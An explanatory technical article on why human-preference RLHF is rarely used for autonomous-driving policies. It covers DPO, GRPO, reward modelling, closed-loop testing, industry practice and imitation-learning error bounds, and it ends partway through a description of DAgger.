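# Human feedback for autonomous driving: why preference-based RLHF is rare and which alternatives are practical

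## How preference-based training works, and what a driving policy produces

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare two outputs and pick the better one. A second network learns from many of these choices to predict which outputs people like, and further training makes the model more likely to produce them. In an early deep-learning version, described in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people judged behaviour rather than text, comparing short stretches of what an agent observed and did. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the method to written answers from the language model GPT-3, and it has since become a standard step in building chatbots.

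The networks that plan a self-driving car's motion learn mainly by imitating recorded human driving. When developers refine these networks afterwards, they seldom use a person's choice between two options as the training signal. This is partly because of the form of the network's output and partly because of what the training formulas require from a human judgement.

### From camera images to a planned path

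A driving policy is the trained model that turns sensor input, a route and the car's own state into a planned motion. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical format, used in a public dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo. The policy receives images from eight cameras that cover the full circle around the car, a route command (straight, left or right), and the car's positions, velocity and acceleration over the past 4 seconds. It returns the car's path for the next 5 seconds as 20 pairs of coordinates, one every quarter of a second. These points are called waypoints. A trajectory is the path together with its timing, so the same curve driven at 30 km/h and at 60 km/h counts as two trajectories.

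*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a policy from the chipmaker NVIDIA, uses two front cameras in its experiments and plans 64 waypoints spaced a tenth of a second apart. Its developers found that noise in recorded positions interfered with training, so the network predicts an acceleration and a curvature for each step, and a simple model of vehicle motion converts these into positions. In simulation, a separate controller computes the commands that keep the car on the planned path. One pass through the system takes 99 milliseconds, so it can replan about ten times a second.

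For any one scene a policy can usually produce several plans. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, use a Waymo model that emits small motion steps one after another, much as a language model emits words. Repeated sampling, followed by a merging step, gives 12 candidate trajectories. Each candidate has a probability, which *AutoDrive-P3* (2026) defines as a product over waypoints:

$$\pi(\tau \mid o) = \prod_{t} \pi(w_t \mid o, w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

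Here $o$ stands for everything the policy receives, $\tau$ for the trajectory and $w_t$ for its waypoint at time $t$. Preference training raises or lowers this probability. Some policies produce the whole path at once by gradually removing noise from a random one, which makes the probability harder to compute. Alpamayo-R1 generates its plans that way on the road but also learns a version made of discrete steps, partly so that reinforcement learning can use the probability of each step.

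### Copying first, refining afterwards

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes the usual training in two stages. The first is imitation learning. Developers collect demonstrations, which are recordings of people driving, and train the policy to match what the human driver did. If the policy outputs waypoints, the training loss is typically a distance between its path and the driver's. If it outputs discrete steps, the loss is the negative log-probability of the driver's steps, so training makes those steps more likely. The datasets can be very large. Alpamayo-R1's data comprise 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries.

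Copying human driving has limits that more data may not remove. A loss that measures distance from the human path gives two equally distant plans the same score, even if one brakes hard for no reason. The recording also shows only one of the acceptable responses to a scene. So the second stage, post-training, refines the copied policy with another signal, such as a preference between two trajectories or a numerical score for each.

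*Poutine* (2025) is a simple example of the sequence. Its developers first trained a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and answers in text) to predict driving trajectories, then refined it with reinforcement learning on 416 scenes for which people had scored possible trajectories. The refinement raised its score on Waymo's human-rated scale from 7.91 to 7.99 out of 10. The refined version placed first in Waymo's 2025 challenge and the unrefined version second, but nearly all of the model's competence came from the initial training.

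Imitation isn't strictly necessary, though doing without it is still the exception. *DriveZero* (2026) trained a planner from scratch by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic built from real logs. The planner had direct access to the positions of other vehicles, and a camera-based policy then learned from its drives.

### From comparisons to a reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out the standard RLHF procedure for language models, and it carries over to trajectories with little change of notation. Starting from the copied policy, developers sample two outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the same input $x$ and ask a person which is better. They then assume that each output has a hidden reward $r$, and that the rewards govern the choice through the Bradley–Terry model:

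$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a car comes up behind a stopped bus. The trajectory that waits has a reward of 2, and the one that squeezes past has a reward of 1. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that people will prefer waiting about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The formula therefore allows for disagreement between raters, and how evenly they split indicates how close the two options are.

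The rewards are unknown, so a reward model estimates them. This model is usually a copy of the policy that outputs a single number. For each comparison with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the winner 1 point higher than the loser, and 1.31, with a larger correction, if it scores the winner 1 point lower.

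The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every trajectory in a scene changes no prediction, so comparisons within a scene can't determine the zero point of the reward scale. This matters little for a chatbot, but for a car it means that a reward model fitted this way can rank two trajectories correctly and still contain no information about whether either was acceptable.

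In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy $\pi$ to earn a high reward without moving far from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

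The first term raises the probability of high-scoring outputs. The second, the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence penalty, grows as the new policy favours outputs that the old one rarely produced. The reward model is reliable only for outputs similar to those people compared. Without the penalty, optimisation would push the policy towards unfamiliar outputs that the reward model scores too highly. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single output.

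The exact solution to this trade-off is a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the copied policy in the bus example is equally likely to wait or squeeze past, the reward gap of 1 makes waiting 2.7 times as likely as squeezing past when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$. Because the formula multiplies by the copied policy's probability, a manoeuvre that policy almost never produces starts with a very low probability. In practice it may never appear among the samples, and Yang and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can't improve a behaviour that never appears.

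### DPO and GRPO

Two shortcuts through this procedure dominate recent work on driving. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model. They solved the formula for the best policy backwards, to express the reward through the policy's own probabilities, and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model. The awkward normalising constant cancels, because only the gap matters, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

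$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred trajectory has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected one. At the start both are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred trajectory and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 1$ the policy implies an 80% chance that a person would choose the preferred one, and the loss drops to 0.22. Each update raises the probability of the preferred trajectory and lowers that of the rejected one, with the strongest push on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly.

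The loss again depends only on a difference, so it can fall while both trajectories become less probable, provided the rejected one loses more probability. The lost probability then goes to trajectories that nobody compared, which is one reason to keep some imitation in training. When Xu, Jerfel and colleagues applied DPO without first fine-tuning on the trajectories that people had rated highest, the model's plans were on average 3.79 metres from those trajectories, compared with 2.88 metres when they fine-tuned first.

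Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project to train a language model on mathematics problems. For each input the policy samples a group of outputs, and each output $i$ receives a reward $r_i$ from a reward model or a fixed rule. The update then depends on the output's advantage over its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

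If four sampled trajectories score 8, 6, 6 and 4, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first trajectory more likely and the last less likely, while the middle two contribute nothing to the update. A clipping rule stops training from moving a probability further once it has changed by a set fraction in one round, and a KL penalty again keeps the policy close to a reference policy.

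If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scene, which happens often on routine stretches of road. Near-ties are also a problem, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales any spread to the same size. Scores of 8.0, 7.9, 7.9 and 7.8 therefore produce the same advantages as 8, 6, 6 and 4. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this bias for questions that a language model gets right in nearly all or nearly none of its attempts. *Alpamayo-R1* omits the division and uses only the reward minus the group's mean.

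DPO can train on a fixed set of comparisons that people made beforehand. GRPO needs a score for every fresh sample, and DeepSeekMath drew 64 samples per question, so people cannot do the scoring during training. Any human input has to come earlier, through a reward model or stored ratings.

What the policy learns in stage one also affects how well GRPO works. *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving* (2026) reports that policies trained to imitate high-scoring trajectories in addition to the recorded human one started out better but got worse under GRPO, while a policy trained only on the human trajectory kept improving. The additional trajectories improved the final result only when they were close to those the policy already tended to sample.

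### Testing on recordings and testing in motion

An open-loop test runs the policy on recorded driving. The policy makes a plan, the test compares the plan with something, and the recording carries on regardless. The classic measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between planned and reference positions:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert$$

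A plan that stays 1 metre to the left of the recorded path throughout has an ADE of 1 metre. So does one that starts on the path and drifts steadily to 2 metres off, although one may be harmless and the other heading for a kerb. ADE also penalises reasonable alternatives. If the recorded driver went round a parked van and the policy waits behind it, the error after 5 seconds is large even though the plan may be good. Across 19 entries to Waymo's challenge, Xu, Lin and colleagues found that a lower ADE was only mildly related to a better score from human ratings. A common variant, minADE, uses the best of several sampled plans (six for Alpamayo-R1). A low minADE shows that the set contained a good plan, but not that the car would have followed it.

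In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what it meets next, in a simulator or on a road. Results from the two kinds of test can differ widely. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, a popular benchmark that checks a 4-second plan made from a recorded moment, 86–95% of the turn plans from four leading models succeeded. In photorealistic closed-loop simulators, those four models and two other leading ones passed only 36% of the turns on average, even under a more lenient rule. Replays of the recorded human drives passed 88–100%.

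Much of the gap comes from small errors that build on each other. Inside a junction, one model planned a path more than a metre off the human line in 2–3% of frames when it started from the human driver's positions, and in 12% when it started from positions it had reached itself. Turning the car 4 degrees towards a model's weaker side at the junction entry made three models fail 18–32% of turns they otherwise passed. Correcting the plans, typically by less than 2 degrees, fixed about half of the failed turns. Over a 30-metre plan, a 2-degree error gives an ADE of about half a metre, which would be an excellent result in most open-loop tables.

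*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), another survey, also lists causes outside the policy for the disagreement between the two kinds of test, including controller details and simulator dynamics. A plan can end in the right place but have intermediate waypoints that a controller can't follow well. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) smoothed those waypoints while keeping the endpoint fixed, and its entry won a closed-loop driving competition. Closed-loop results also need careful interpretation. In the Alpamayo-R1 simulations, for example, the other vehicles and pedestrians followed their recorded paths whatever the car did.

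### How a trajectory differs from a chat answer

None of the formulas above is specific to language, so in principle preference training should transfer directly to driving. The difficulties come from asking people to judge trajectories, which are continuous curves, rather than text they can read. The outcome of a turn can depend on a difference of a couple of degrees in heading, which a person looking at a plotted path or a video may well not notice.

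A rater of text reads a finished answer, but a 5-second driving plan is a forecast that the next plan may replace after a tenth of a second. A single rating of the whole plan doesn't show whether the problem was in the first half-second or the last, and both DPO and basic GRPO apply that rating to every step. Labeling driving frame by frame could help, but people commonly dismiss it as impractical.

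To compare the path a car took with one it might have taken, a person also has to guess what other road users would have done, whereas two answers to a question are both complete when someone compares them. Waymo's raters could play each candidate trajectory against the recorded movements of surrounding traffic, but a driver who would have braked for the car in reality doesn't brake in the recording.

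Finally, a driving policy's errors can cause physical harm. A chat model in training can produce thousands of bad answers using only some computing time, and GRPO needs such samples because it learns by comparing better outputs with worse ones. On a public road, a bad sample is a near miss or a crash, so exploration has to stay in recordings and simulators, despite their weaknesses. Preference pairs also don't record how serious an error was. The DPO loss treats a rejected trajectory that braked slightly late the same way as one that hit a cyclist, because each is just the loser of one pair.

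## Why human preferences are rarely used to train driving policies

A common explanation for the rarity of RLHF in driving is that people can't practically give preferences on every frame. *Optimizing Autonomous Driving for Safety* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2024) asserts both the rarity and this explanation in passing, without a count of existing methods or a labelling trial. The paper proposes inferring preferences from the bodily signals and driving of people in a simulator, but this work was at an early stage, and the paper reports no trained policy.

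Standard RLHF doesn't require people to label frames, so the objection to frame labeling, though valid, can't be the main reason RLHF is rare in driving.

### What a single frame can show

Two cars travel side by side at the same speed and start braking at the same moment, one at 1.0 m/s² and the other at 1.5 m/s². The first car's lead grows as $\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5 - 1.0)\,t^2$. After one frame (0.1 seconds at 10 frames a second), it is 2.5 millimetres ahead, and a rater comparing the two drives would see practically identical pictures. After 4 seconds it is 4 metres ahead, which can be the difference between stopping before a pedestrian crossing and stopping on it.

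Showing the rater the exact accelerations wouldn't help much, because whether 1.5 is better than 1.0 depends on what happens next. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) discusses this problem for preferences between single actions. An algorithm can use these preferences easily, since the policy only has to pick the preferred action in each state, but they are hard for a person to give because the person has to know the long-term outcome of both actions.

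The volume of data also discourages labeling. An hour of driving at 10 frames a second contains 36,000 frames, and at 5 seconds per frame a rater would need 50 hours to label them. The rater would spend most of that time on frames almost identical to the ones before.

Even so, people can give feedback for every time step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes reward sketching, in which a person watches a recording and draws a curve with the mouse whose height shows how well things are going at each step. This solves the volume problem but not the forecasting problem. For the two braking cars, the curves would probably not separate until a few seconds after the decision that mattered.

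Sun and colleagues illustrate useful feedback with a rapid lane change that avoids a collision but frightens the passenger. The lane change takes several seconds, and the passenger can judge it as a whole.

### Comparing clips instead

The raters in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compared pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long. For Atari games, each clip covered 25 time steps, or 1.7 seconds. The rater picked the better clip, called a tie or answered "can't tell", usually within 3 to 5 seconds. The researchers collected 5,500 answers per game, about 5 hours of work. At the US minimum wage, the rating cost roughly $36 per game, compared with $25 for computing.

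One of the games was Enduro, in which the player drives a car and tries to overtake others. The researchers blanked out the score and the speedometer, and told raters to favour clips in which the car passed others and didn't get passed. The resulting agent did better than one trained on the game's real score with A3C, a standard algorithm. A car driven at random rarely overtakes another, so the real score gave A3C little to learn from early on, whereas the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

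In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to keep level with other cars in Enduro, using about 1,300 comparisons they made themselves. The agent stayed almost exactly even with moving cars for a substantial part of the episode, though changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

The raters saw very little of the driving. A full Atari run lasted 50 million time steps, or about 930 hours of play, while the 5,500 pairs of clips contained only about 5 hours of footage. The reward model scored the rest. Even if someone wanted to cover a whole hour of driving, 1.7-second clips would make about 1,060 pairs, which would take an hour and a half to compare at 5 seconds each.

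Clips were also more informative than single frames, which would have required significantly more comparisons to get the same results on simulated robot tasks. Very short clips saved little time because raters needed a while to work out what was happening. The researchers therefore chose roughly the shortest clips for which judging time rose in proportion to length.

A video game is a poor substitute for traffic because a crash harms no one and most of what matters is on the screen. Driving clips would probably also need a different length, since the two braking cars would be only 72 centimetres apart after 1.7 seconds. In another game, Q*bert, the agent trained on human choices between clips never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Still, Enduro shows that RLHF can't be ruled out just because people can't judge single frames.

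### From one choice to a reward for every step

Reinforcement learning in these experiments still needed a reward at each time step. The reward model supplied one by assuming that a clip's value is the sum of the values of its steps. If $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ is the estimated reward for taking action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers clip $A$ to clip $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \hat r(o^A_t, a^A_t) - \sum_t \hat r(o^B_t, a^B_t)\Big)$$

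This is the Bradley–Terry model with sums in place of single rewards. If the rater picks $A$, the training loss pushes the estimate for every step in $A$ up and for every step in $B$ down, all by the same amount. The choice doesn't show which step decided it.

That information comes from the overlap between clips. Suppose $A$ consists of three steps of steady cruising, $B$ consists of a cruising step, a swerve and another cruising step, and the rater picks $A$. Training then raises the reward for cruising three times and lowers it twice, for a net increase of one step, and lowers the reward for the swerve once. Over thousands of comparisons, the changes roughly cancel out for events common to winners and losers, while events that appear mostly in losing clips end up with a low reward.

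A reward model trained on human preferences can easily penalize the wrong feature when two features occur together. If most of the swerves in the data happened on wet roads, the model may learn to give low rewards for driving in rain. Kaufmann and colleagues note that each comparison carries little information, which makes reward models prone to this error.

The delay between a mistake and its visible effect is a more serious problem in driving. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 32 metres to stop at a comfortable 3 m/s². If the policy starts braking one second late, it has 18 metres left and must brake at 5.3 m/s². A rater who sees only a short clip of this harsh braking will probably prefer almost any smooth clip, even though braking hard was right by then and the mistake happened before the clip began. Reinforcement learning can trace a bad situation back to earlier decisions, but only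 if the reward model penalises being too fast and too close. If it penalises hard braking instead, further training will discourage the action that prevents the crash.

Longer clips are more likely to include the cause, but they spread each choice over more steps. A 20-second clip at 10 steps a second has 200 steps. For future work, Yang and colleagues suggest more localised feedback around key moments such as lane changes, yielding and near-collisions.

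Clips are also harder to compare when they start from different situations. If one begins on an empty road and the other behind a reversing lorry, the rater's choice may reflect the situation more than the driving. Wirth and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no algorithm they knew of could handle preferences between trajectories with different initial states. The Atari clips generally started from different states, and the method still worked in most of the games. Its raters were told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, which would be harder in traffic, where a good driver's main achievement is often to have avoided the situation. Developers can avoid the problem by comparing several plans for the same moment, but then the rater has to judge drives that never happened.

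### Signals that developers already have

RLHF is most attractive for behaviour that people can recognise but can't demonstrate. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, for example, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Nobody could have shown the robot how to move its joints. Driving is nearly the opposite, because millions of people demonstrate it every day.

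A recorded drive also contains the frame-level information that is hard to collect from raters. When a driver slows down for a cyclist, the recording shows a suitable action at every moment of the manoeuvre, with no extra labelling. An hour of driving therefore provides 36,000 examples of what to do, one per frame. Preferences can still help, because Kaufmann and colleagues point out that learning from demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. But preferences have to improve on a policy that has already learned to drive fairly well from demonstrations.

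Much of that improvement can come from automatic checks. Given the positions of the car, the road edge and other road users, a program can test a trajectory for collisions, lane departures, progress and harsh acceleration. Yang and colleagues describe such rewards as easy to compute, easy to reproduce and widely used on standard benchmarks. A collision test also works on unfamiliar trajectories, where a learned reward model may be unreliable.

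Preferences are a clumsy way to teach a policy not to crash. The Atari reward model included a 10% chance that raters answer at random, so its predicted preference could never exceed 95%, even if one drive was clean and the other ended in a collision. Wirth and colleagues suggest that preferences about high-risk trajectories might deserve extra weight to prevent major accidents, but the methods they surveyed weighted all preferences equally. Developers can set the penalty for a collision directly with a rule.

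The checks do fail in some of the situations that matter most. Xu and colleagues, who present Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset, give the example of a flock of birds, which has no clear outline for computing a time to collision. Rules that penalise leaving the road can reject a sensible swerve onto the verge, and comfort rules can penalise the hard manoeuvre needed to avoid a falling scooter. Yang and colleagues add that fixed rules often miss whether a lane change is natural or a yield is well timed. Human judgement is useful in these situations, but they are a small part of driving.

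Academic incentives probably also favor rule-based rewards. NAVSIM, the default benchmark for many recent papers, produces a rule-based driving score that researchers can use directly as a training reward. Public human ratings are much scarcer. The WOD-E2E release includes them for 479 validation scenes, with three rated trajectories in each, or 1,437 scores. Waymo withheld the ratings for the test scenes for use in its competition.

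### Finding and judging the important moments

On most stretches of road, two competent plans are nearly the same, so comparing them provides very little information. Xu and colleagues measured how rare the more demanding moments are in a set of Waymo logs covering 6,391,012 miles. They used rules and a multimodal language model to search automatically for events such as debris in the road, cyclists losing control and emergency vehicles blocking the way. The search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers then accepted about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the original miles.

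That is about one mile in 3,100. A person watching randomly chosen footage of driving at 30 miles an hour would need around 100 hours to find one such mile. The search makes finding these miles manageable, but it relies on a large fleet and on software that has already labelled the objects, maps and movements in the logs, and few academic groups have either.

Raters need more context and training to judge these moments than to compare two short videos. Waymo's raters first watched the whole segment to understand the event, then looked for the earliest frame in which it was visible. Before scoring possible trajectories, they could move back and forth through a 20-second scene showing the camera images, the map and all other road users. They were also trained, whereas the Atari contractors got a one- or two-sentence description of the task and some brief guidance.

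Still, labour cost alone doesn't explain why RLHF is rare. Assuming ten minutes per comparison, which may be an overestimate, 5,500 comparisons would take about 920 hours. A company running a robotaxi fleet could easily afford that.

Keeping the labels current is harder. In the Atari experiments, when all the comparisons were collected at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" concludes that people generally need to give feedback while the policy is learning, because its behaviour keeps changing. A driving developer would therefore have to find new scenes, generate new drives and brief raters again as the policy improves, whereas an automatic check only needs to be rerun.

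### Trying the wrong manoeuvre

The Atari agents started by playing randomly, and raters compared 500 pairs of clips from that stage. A driving developer has to run such experiments in simulation. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls it critical that the simulated traffic reacts to the car. A human judgement of a simulated drive can't be more trustworthy than those reactions.

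Simulation also weakens the case for asking people. A simulator already tracks every vehicle and kerb, so it can detect a collision or a near miss without a human rater. A developer with a simulator realistic enough for preference training therefore has most of what it needs for reinforcement learning with automatic rewards. I think this and the supply of demonstrations explain more of why preferences are rarely used than the trouble with frames does.

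### How rare the practice is

How rare RLHF is in autonomous driving depends on how the term is defined. Kaufmann and colleagues define it broadly to include corrections and implicit reactions as well as comparisons, so training on takeovers could qualify. Training on people's stated preferences between two drives is much rarer.

Yang and colleagues' 2026 survey gives the best overview of published methods. Its section on preference-based training describes six methods in detail and doesn't mention people comparing trajectories in any of them. The preferences come from sources such as safety rules, a vision-language model, expert takeovers and individual driving habits. For one method, the survey mentions rankings of candidate trajectories but doesn't identify who or what ranked them.

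Only a handful of works elsewhere in the survey use human judgements. DriveCritic trains a vision-language model to evaluate driving, using pairwise human preferences. Poutine uses human scores instead of pairwise choices. The survey also lists Sun and colleagues' system as an example of RLHF, although their paper only describes the framework and initial software. The survey may have missed some work, especially inside companies, but this list is very short for a field with dozens of recent post-training methods.

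Developers' public statements suggest something similar. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in simulation, where a model called the Critic evaluates the driving. The Critic also flags poor driving on real roads, and Waymo then generates better alternatives and adds them to the training data. Waymo used to rely heavily on data from manual driving, but its fully autonomous mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage.

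By August 2026, Waymo was using the Critic to examine millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of miles in simulation. The Critic assesses safety, compliance with traffic law, how smoothly the car turns and how comfortable its braking feels. One might expect a company to ask people about the last two. Waymo uses feedback from riders and communities to find things that need improvement. It doesn't explain in either post what the Critic was trained on, so the training data may well include human ratings.

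Tesla's *Article 39*, a page about regulation of its supervised self-driving system, describes a neural network that learns to imitate high-quality, safe human driving. It presents collision avoidance, safe distances and smoothness as results of that learning. NVIDIA (2026) announced AlpaGym, a framework that trains driving models on the consequences of their decisions in simulation. Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* suggests uses for NVIDIA's large driving model, including labelling scenes with plausible trajectories and evaluating smaller models, tasks that human raters might otherwise do.

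There is less evidence on the British company Wayve. The University of Cambridge's *Wayve autonomous car* puts Wayve's training data at tens of petabytes from the real world, but we can't tell from that figure how the company refines its models afterwards.

The Chinese carmaker Li Auto may be an exception. 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches* describes Li Auto's move from imitating human drivers to reinforcement learning with synthetic data and simulation. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), the company's MindVLA-o1 model uses closed-loop reinforcement learning and an in-house world simulator. These descriptions don't rule out that Li Auto also uses human preferences, and it may have used them to train the earlier MindVLA model, whose presentation was covered in Gasgoo's *Li Auto unveils next-gen autonomous driving architecture MindVLA* (2025).

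In their public statements, developers talk mainly about demonstrations, simulation and automated evaluation, and human comparisons are not prominent among the signals they describe. These statements are limited evidence of how developers train their policies, because companies choose what to publicise and a blog post is not a full account of a training process.

### Preference training without human preferences

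Although human preferences are rarely used, preference losses have become common in driving research. The DPO formula is the same whether a person, a collision checker or a language model chose the preferred trajectory. A paper can therefore report "preference alignment" even if no person compared any trajectories.

Whether the preference labels come from a rule or from people affects what the policy learns. Suppose a car can pass a cyclist with 1 metre of space or wait two seconds and pass with 2 metres. A rule that checks only for contact and rewards progress will rank the first plan higher, but many people would prefer the second. DPO will train the policy towards whichever plan is labelled "preferred", and the training loss can fall just as much with either label.

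Human input can also be used less directly. TakeAD, one of the methods in Yang and colleagues' survey, builds its preference pairs from events in which an expert took over from the policy. The expert corrects the driving instead of comparing two clips, but the resulting pair still reflects a human judgement. DriveCritic uses people's comparisons of trajectories to train an evaluator, which can then rank new plans without them. Yang and colleagues suggest using it to choose among a policy's candidate plans while the car is driving, so human preferences would affect the car's behaviour without changing the policy.

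## Learning from recorded human driving

Imitation learning needs no separate judge, because recorded drives supply both the inputs and the targets. A program picks a moment in a drive, uses everything recorded up to that moment as the input, and uses the path the car followed over the next few seconds as the target.

Yang and colleagues write the training objective as an average over $N$ such examples:

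$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is the input, $y_i$ is what the driver did, $\theta$ is the policy's adjustable parameters, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the policy's output is from the driver's action. The formula contains no term for whether the driver did well. The only human judgement imitation learning relies on is the implicit one that whatever the driver did was right. Inattentive and skilled driving therefore get equal weight unless developers filter the recordings.

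The choice of loss matters when good drivers do different things. Suppose half of the recorded drivers pass 2 metres to the left of a fallen branch and the other half pass 2 metres to the right. If a policy outputs a single path and is trained to minimise squared distance from the recorded ones, the lowest-loss path goes straight into the branch. Its squared error is always 4, whereas a path on either side has an error of 0 half the time and 16 the other half, for an average of 8. A policy that learns probabilities over trajectories can represent both options. However, it will tend to reproduce them as often as they occur in the data, so a manoeuvre that 2% of drivers choose will be rare in its plans even where it is the best one.

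### How small errors grow

The recordings show what to do in situations that human drivers got into, but the policy has to act in situations that result from its own driving. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that this difference can make the total error grow with the square of the length of the task.

Suppose a drive has $T$ steps and the policy's action differs from the driver's with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the situations the driver met. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be $T\varepsilon$. With an error rate of 0.001 and 200 steps (20 seconds at ten steps a second), that is 0.2 mistakes per drive.

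But a mistake also moves the car. Assume the worst, that after its first mistake the car is somewhere no recorded driver has been and the policy gets every later step wrong. A first mistake at step $t$ then costs $T - t + 1$. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the expected cost is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \approx 20$$

The exact figure is 18.8, because a drive can have only one first mistake. That is still more than 90 times the original 0.2.

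It can get worse, because $\varepsilon$ is an average and the mistakes may all fall at the start. An average rate of 0.001 over 200 steps allows a 20% chance of a mistake at step one and no chance of one later. A 20% chance of 200 wrong steps gives an expected cost of 40. This matches the general bound, where $J$ is the expected total cost and $\pi^*$ is the human driver:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

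Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this bound cannot be tightened in general, because some problems reach it. They also give a bound that grows only linearly with $T$, $J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$, but it requires the error rate $\varepsilon$ to be measured in the situations that the policy itself gets into. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to $J(\pi)$ if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

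In the proof, the policy takes over from the expert one step at a time. A drive in which the policy controls the first 50 steps and the expert the rest differs from one in which the policy controls the first 51 only in who chooses the 51st action. The policy gets that action wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ on average, and a mistake adds at most $u$ to the total loss. The proof then sums these increases over all $T$ steps.

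With $u = 1$, the bound for the same 200 steps is 0.2. If the expert needs two seconds to undo a mistake, at a cost of 1 per step, $u$ is 20 and the bound is 4. If the mistake can't be undone, $u$ can be as high as 200 and the bound returns to 40. Driving includes all of these cases. Drifting 20 centimetres in a wide lane has almost no consequence. After pulling out in front of a lorry, even an expert may be unable to recover.

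*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) disputes that copying is inherently this fragile. Under the older analysis, a task twice as long needs four times as many recorded drives for the same accuracy. Foster, Block and Misra proved that a policy trained to maximise the log-probability of the expert's actions needs only twice as many, provided the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and the policy uses one set of parameters throughout the task. Under those conditions, interactive help from the expert can't improve the general guarantee. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make the copied policy worse relative to the expert.

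I put limited weight on this result for driving. The proof assumes that some setting of the policy's parameters reproduces the expert exactly, but human drivers aren't that consistent, and they can use information the car's cameras don't capture. For experts who vary their actions, Foster and colleagues found that quadratic growth is unavoidable without further conditions, such as mistakes being recoverable. They also accept that interactive labelling may help in practice. The result is still a reason to prefer log-probability losses to distances between waypoints, since squared and absolute errors don't have the same guarantee.

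### Labelling the situations the policy gets into

To get the smaller bound, a policy has to make few mistakes in situations of its own making. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) that collects training examples in exactly those situations:

1. An expert drives, and the policy learns to copy the recordings.
2. The policy drives, and the system records the situations it gets into.
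3. The expert gives the right action for each of those situations.
4. The developers add the new examples to the old ones, retrain the policy on all of them and go back to step 2.

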